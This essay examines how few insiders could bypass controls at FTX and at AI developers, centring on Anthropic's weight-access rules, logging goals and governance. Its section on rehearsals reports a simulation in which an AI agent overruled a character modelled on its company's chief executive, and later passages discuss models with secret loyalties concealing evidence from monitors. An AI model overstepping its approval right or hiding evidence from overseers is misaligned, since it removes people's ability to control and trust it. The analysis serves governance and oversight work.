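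Adding signatures would have done little, because the people available to sign depended on Bankman-Fried. The managers who took over FTX found that Bankman-Fried, Wang and the head of engineering, Nishad Singh, controlled nearly everything, and that Bankman-Fried had the final say (Nair, 2023, *FTX's collapse was caused by 'incompetence and greed', report says*). FTX had no internal audit function and almost no supervision by a board.

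Wang and Singh could probably have obstructed Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2023) quotes a former employee who thought losing either of them would finish the company. Yet Wang helped write the privileges, and the CFTC alleged in a separate complaint that Singh built exemptions for Alameda at Bankman-Fried's direction. Singh testified that he had wanted to resign because he knew he was taking part in something "heinously criminal". The two men were no longer independent of Bankman-Fried, even though he could hardly do without them.

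Colleagues who objected fared badly. According to the new managers' report, someone who raised problems with the leadership lost most of a bonus and refused an instruction to apologise to Bankman-Fried. Alameda fired a lawyer who had expressed concern about its lack of controls. An assessor can look for this pattern elsewhere by comparing the later pay, promotions and departures of people who refused requests and people who agreed to them.

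An approval log would not have revealed Alameda's privileges, because its withdrawals needed no special approval. The assessor has to ask which accounts, machines or projects are exempt from a rule that applies to everyone else, who requested each exemption, and who benefits. At an AI developer, a project might run without logging, or a block of compute might have no usage limit. Bankman-Fried told the jury that his biggest mistake was having no dedicated risk team, but a team he could dismiss might have found Alameda's exemption without being able to end it.

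### Warning signs and their innocent causes

Company records can also suggest where to look first.

| Warning sign | Record to check | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no refusals | Approval log, including withdrawn and amended requests | Staff correct weak requests before they submit them |
| Approvals within seconds | Times when each approver opened and answered the request | The approver had already discussed it in a meeting |
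| The same pair approving each other | Log sorted by requester and approver | Only two qualified people work that shift |
| People in two roles | Lists of approvers matched with personnel records | Someone is covering for a vacancy |
| Old delegations | Start date, end date and last use of each delegation | An approver works part-time and needs regular cover |
| Frequent emergency use | Emergency log matched with incident reports | A system is unreliable, or engineers lack an ordinary tool for a common repair |

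A log with no refusals is stronger evidence of careless approval when it covers more requests. If careful approvers would refuse 5% of requests, a log of 40 requests would still have a 13% chance of containing no refusals (0.95⁴⁰), so their absence is weak evidence. With 200 requests, the chance falls to about 0.004%. However, nobody knows the proper refusal rate for a given company, and it should fall as staff learn what approvers want. An assessor can get better evidence by reading a sample of approved requests and judging how many should have been refused.

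Whether a frequently repeated pair of approvers is suspicious depends on the size of the team. If three people approve each other's requests at random, they form three pairs, and each pair should account for about a third of the approvals. A team of twelve has 66 pairs, so each should account for about 1.5%. A pair with 30% of the approvals is therefore normal in the small team but very unusual in the large one.

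Several signs together may have a single cause. If a team loses half its staff, the remaining staff will approve requests quickly, rely on the same partners, cover two roles and use emergency access more often. An assessor who added a point for each sign would rate this team as highly suspicious when it mainly needs to hire people. Understaffing still shrinks the real coalition, so it needs fixing even when the cause is innocent.

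Missing records deserve more attention than unusual ones. At FTX, staff approved expenses with emoji in a chat program, and some conversations used messages that deleted themselves. Nair reports that people got approval for transfers of tens of millions of dollars this way. A young company may have kept these habits from when everyone worked in one room, but once the messages are gone, nobody can check who agreed to what, so the assessor should count those approvals as absent.

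### Rehearsing an improper request

Senior leaders rarely make improper requests, so records contain little about how approvers would respond to one. A company can rehearse such a request, for example by having the chief executive ask for an unreleased model's weights to be copied to a private computer by that evening, saying that a confidential partner needs them and there is no time for the usual form.

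The board, or a committee that does not report to the chief executive, should authorise the exercise and agree the limits beforehand:

- The file is a harmless dummy, and the system blocks any real transfer.
- Staff know that rehearsals happen, but not when.
- The leader may invent a reason but may not threaten anyone's job or visa.
- A named director can stop the exercise at any moment.
- Whoever runs the hotline for whistleblowers knows the dates, so that a report doesn't start a real investigation.
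- Organisers tell everyone involved the truth the same day, and nobody suffers for complying.

The leader must not learn who complied, because the rehearsal would then give a future plotter a tested list of willing approvers. With the leader's consent, an outside firm could send the requests in the leader's name and keep individual answers confidential. The board would receive only company-wide totals, since totals for a line with three approvers might identify people.

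The main measurement is whether the approvals collected would have been enough to carry out the action. Organisers should also record how many approvers noticed something wrong, how many refused, how many told someone outside the leader's reporting line, and how long it took for a director to hear about it. Interviews afterwards can show whether those who approved believed the story, and so need better information, or doubted it and approved anyway, and so need better protection. Organisers could also have the leader try a second approver in the same reporting line after a refusal, to see whether the first approver's objection reaches the second.

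Even if all nine approvers refuse, the system may still have a serious weakness. If each had a 28% chance of complying, independently of the others, all nine would still refuse about one time in twenty. At that rate, with three approvers in each of three lines, a leader would have a one-in-four chance of finding a willing person in every line.

Refusal is also weak evidence for reasons that testing more approvers would not fix. Some staff will guess that a strange request is a test, and refusing is safe in a test because the leader cannot retaliate. A real plotter could prepare for months, choose a moment when approvers were frightened or exhausted, and approach only the people most likely to agree. In a crisis, the same pressure might sway all nine at once. Compliance is more informative because it shows that a simple request was enough at least once, although some of those who complied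 may have guessed that the file was a dummy.

Companies that give approval rights to AI agents can repeat a rehearsal many times. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional company safety team to test how an agent might act if it believed its employer was hiding a serious safety risk. The agent overruled a character based on Anthropic's chief executive. A company can learn little from this about human approvers, who have careers to lose. The agent's behavior is also a concern, because an approver should refuse and report an improper request, and an agent that overrules people on its own initiative exceeds its approval right.

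### What the assessor can conclude

If an assessor finds two people who can together copy the weights, the real minimum is two or fewer. Failing to find a coalition smaller than the stated one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because only a few insiders may know about an exemption.

Two assessors who work separately can estimate how many paths to the protected action they both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one finds eight paths, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's paths, which suggests that the second's six are about half of all the paths, for a total of about twelve. Together they found ten, so about two remain. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that every path is equally easy to find, and both assessors would tend to miss a path that somebody had deliberately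 hidden, as FTX's insiders hid Alameda's privileges.

The result can also go out of date. An assessor who examined Ronin in October 2021 would have found that Sky Mavis needed a partner, but a month later it no longer did. A company can rerun the calculation automatically whenever someone's permissions change, but a person has to recheck reporting lines, supplier access and personal leverage.

An assessor cannot tell from permissions whether anyone intends to misuse them, or from a good record whether approvers would resist their own chief executive. The conclusion should therefore be narrow. In the worked example, once the company has removed the emergency restore and the administrator's power to act alone, the assessor could write that the smallest coalition found was three people from two dependence groups, and list the systems examined and the date. The evidence would not support a claim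 that copying the weights always requires at least three people.

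## What frontier AI developers have disclosed about their controls

An assessor inside a company can export its permissions and count the coalitions that could bypass its controls, but outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes. Companies have good reason to leave things out, since a thief could use a list of approvers to choose whom to bribe. Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated safety goals, with some details removed to avoid helping attackers. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight of the company.

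Anthropic is a useful case because it has written that a developer's controls should restrain the developer's own chief executive. But its documents mix controls it says it already uses, goals it has set for itself, and measures it recommends to the whole industry, and it makes very different promises about each.

### Two people for access to the weights

In 2023 Anthropic advised every frontier developer to adopt two-party control. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for access to its own model weights, which Anthropic (2026) reproduces in its history of the policy. Under this plan, nobody would keep permanent, powerful access. An employee who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get approval for temporary access. In May 2025 Anthropic announced two-party authorisation for access to weights as part of its ASL-3 protections,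 the safeguards it uses for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

If the rule works as announced, the smallest coalition that can gain access has at most two members, because two people can get it by the ordinary route. The 2024 plan called for "employee approval" but did not require the approver to come from another reporting line. A chief executive who can dismiss both employees needs no other leader's help to gain access. The plan also proposed an Executive Risk Council to oversee security, but executive leadership would sponsor it, so it would not add an independent group.

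Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Removing accounts gives a hacker fewer targets, but it doesn't necessarily enlarge the smallest coalition that can bypass the controls. The traffic block probably helps more against copying, because someone has to lift it before the weights can leave. In the post, Anthropic doesn't say who can lift it or how many people must agree.

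Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running AI agents with weaker protections. A warning or a better default is enough to prevent an engineer's mistake, but a chief executive who wants an agent without the protections would ignore the warning. These controls therefore restrain leaders only if turning the protections off also requires someone else's consent.

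### Why the 2025 standard left out sophisticated insiders

In the month it announced two-party authorisation, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined as insiders who had access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access.

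Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard mainly addressed the risk that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. On that view, the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. The other risk the standard addressed was that AI systems might sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

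This reasoning makes sense for terrorism, where the danger grows with the number of people who have the model. It doesn't apply to a power grab, where the danger comes from one person having exclusive use of a strong model. Anthropic didn't claim otherwise, and it had expressly declined to promise that "ASL-3 security" would protect against the company's own leaders.

### Are a cloud provider's executives insiders?

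The exclusion led to a dispute over whether it covers people who don't work for Anthropic. In late 2025 an outside critic argued that Anthropic was in breach of its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, because its model Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these providers ordered such a team to take the weights, the team could get to the machines, alter the access logs and copy what was in memory. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, but wanted the policy to mean what it appeared to mean. The critic also argued that the exclusion could not cover executives at other companies, because "insiders" meant Anthropic's own staff.

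Anthropic staff disagreed. One said the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where its models run, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. Another thought "insider" naturally covered anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, and said the threat the critic described was out of scope. This employee considered cloud workers who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights to be in scope, and believed the company was well protected against them. The employee also said they did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead of the weights themselves.

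The two sides also disagreed about the hardware. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have often found ways in, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the further measures data centres would need.

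The critic's reading of "insider" is closer to ordinary usage, since few people would call a rival company's executive an Anthropic insider. But a list of coalitions depends only on who could actually take the weights, a technical question that the argument left open. If an executive and two engineers at one provider could take them, those three would be a coalition whatever the policy called them. Anthropic's two-party rule would not affect them, because none of them would need an Anthropic employee's approval. Three providers could mean three such coalitions.

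The current policy leaves unclear whether insiders include cloud staff. Its recommendation on insiders covers employees, contractors and "other insiders with maximal levels of access". The policy also recommends that developers who have all joined a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Google is a rival developer and one of Anthropic's cloud providers, so under such a regime Anthropic might stop guarding against a company that runs some of its machines.

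### A recommendation that covers the chief executive

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. For each dangerous capability, it gives Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. One such capability is automated research, meaning AI that can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose AI reaches this point make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need internal rules on use, and controls or monitoring that keep anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around them.

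This recommendation is close to Forethought's call for security that would hold against the most senior insiders. It is weaker because Anthropic would accept "controls and/or monitoring", so a developer could try to meet it by recording everything the chief executive did, without giving anyone the power to refuse the executive's requests.

Anthropic has not promised to follow the recommendation by itself. It says of all its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Before February 2026, its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped that approach because a careful company that paused alone might fall behind, leaving the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace.

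The argument is reasonable for a long pause in training, which could make a company lose its lead, but much less convincing for approvals that restrain a chief executive. Copying weights to an outside computer is seldom urgent, so a company would lose little ground to its rivals by seeking an outsider's consent first. Other parts of the recommendation could set it back more. Dividing access among the most privileged engineers might slow research every day, and a company may not want to commit to all the measures when it can manage only some of them.

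Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety "along the lines of" its recommendations. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying. This last commitment could apply if a competitor adopted much better controls on its own chief executive.

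### What has happened since Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic treats the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their previous rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way likely to speed up progress further. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

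*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. By its own account, Anthropic was therefore already in the situation for which it recommends restraining chief executives.

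On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic would also test a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

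Neither journalist mentions any new limit on what executives may do. More security staff may make the weights harder to steal, including for insiders, and a company that delays a model in a close race shows some willingness to risk falling behind for the sake of safety. But the leaders who ordered the delay can end it. The 14-day wait would restrain them only if someone outside their control could use those days to stop the next step, and neither report describes such a right.

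*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls Anthropic's actions "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise, and argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. That is a good reason to restrict what any one of those people, including Amodei, can do alone. But a policy page updated on 2 December still listed version 3.4 as the newest (Anthropic, 2026), so restraining the chief executive was still only a recommendation three weeks after the company said it had met the threshold.

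### Logging everything

One of Anthropic's plans for this threshold is an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and signs that someone had manipulated a training run. The target date is 1 January 2027. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as public goals against which Anthropic will grade its own progress, not as hard commitments.

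Good logs would make some plots harder, since an engineer who inserted a secret loyalty during training would leave a record. Anthropic has built a related tool that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which could expose somebody who swapped in an altered model. The tool would not help if the approved weights already contained the loyalty.

An incident in spring 2026 shows how much can happen before a company reacts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without filters to block biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip and contained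 it within 90 minutes. By then the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been available through it for about two of them.

According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered these contractor platforms as a source of risk in an earlier safety report, and it raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. A reviewer who used that report to list possible coalitions would also have missed the contractors.

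Logs of a chief executive's actions also need a reader whom the chief executive can't silence. The published goal doesn't specify who will receive the alerts or who can turn the logging off. The AI systems that search the records would presumably be Anthropic's own models, so models with a secret loyalty could conceal evidence of it. Sending a copy of the records to someone outside the company would reduce both problems, but the chief executive could still act without anyone's consent.

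### Review after the decision

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then make the final decision on the report and any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They share the decision with the board and the trust only after making it.

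Outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments might arrive 37 days after the board first sees a decision that the chief executive has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. Even then, the board and the trust would have no vote in most cases.

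The evaluation group METR has carried out one such review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected its findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Public disagreement from a well-informed reviewer can embarrass a company into changing course, but it can't recover weights that someone copied before the review came out.

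Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the full text of each Risk Report, so many people could notice if the published version were misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full text. The company narrowed the group to protect its most sensitive information. This is sound security against spies, but it leaves fewer people able to check the leadership's account.

Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its scaling policy can report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The scaling policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, though Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting and retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not investigators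 confirm them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to represent interests other than those of shareholders, and originally gave it the power to elect some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The company must brief it regularly. The briefings and reviews help the trust find out what is happening at the company, and the need for its approval makes it harder for the chief executive to pick a friendly reviewer.

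The scaling policy requires the trust's consent in one case, which is when Anthropic decides to proceed largely because its own models add little to a high level of risk that AI companies are creating together. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the chief executive can't sway the trust, this means that at least one independent group has to agree.

This veto is real but narrow. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy and so may decide whether the argument played a major part. The veto also applies only to official decisions that rest on a report, so it would not stop someone from secretly copying the weights or running an unguarded model.

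Anthropic can also change the policy without the trust's consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board could therefore remove the trust's veto even if the trust objected, although directors whom the trust had elected might refuse. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between February and July 2026, and at least one strengthened the trust.

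OpenAI's arrangements in October 2024, as Caputo described them, were broadly similar. At both companies, executives ordinarily made the decision, and the people who might have restrained them depended largely on hearing about it in time to act.

### Security levels and legal duties

Anthropic also recommends that developers at the automated-research threshold reach roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels that the research institute RAND defines by how strong an attacker a company should be able to withstand. Anthropic lists SL4 under the threat from outside users and thieves, and puts the restrictions on employees and the chief executive in a separate recommendation. Under this scheme, a developer that announced it had reached SL4 would not have shown that its chief executive needed anyone's consent.

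Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary and does not cover all of the company's legal duties. The company says it addresses laws such as California's SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, in separate compliance documents. A claim to comply with such a law is useful evidence about the smallest coalition that could bypass the controls only if the law specifies who must approve a protected action and who can dismiss those approvers.

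### What outsiders can infer

The table covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has stronger or weaker controls. "Unknown" means the answer isn't clear from Anthropic's scaling policy, roadmap and August security post. The last column gives the number of independent groups that would have to take part for the chief executive to get around the controls.

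| Action or decision | What Anthropic has disclosed | Smallest coalition | Group count for the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to weights | Two-party authorisation | At most two people | One, if both can be any employees |
| Copying weights to an outside computer | Clusters block outgoing traffic by default | Unknown | Unknown |
| Running a model without its safeguards | Some contractors did so in spring 2026, by a route now closed | Unknown | Unknown |
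| Changing access rights or turning off logs | A goal of central records by January 2027 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Taking weights from a cloud provider's machines | Staff say ASL-3 protections apply there | Unknown, and in dispute | Unknown |
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Two people | One, if the chief executive can dismiss the officer |
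| Approving a Risk Report that relies on rivals' risks | Board and trust must also approve | Those two, plus enough directors and trustees to approve | At least two, if the trust is independent |
| Changing the scaling policy | Board approves after consulting the trust | Those two, plus enough directors to approve | Two, if the chief executive cannot sway the board |
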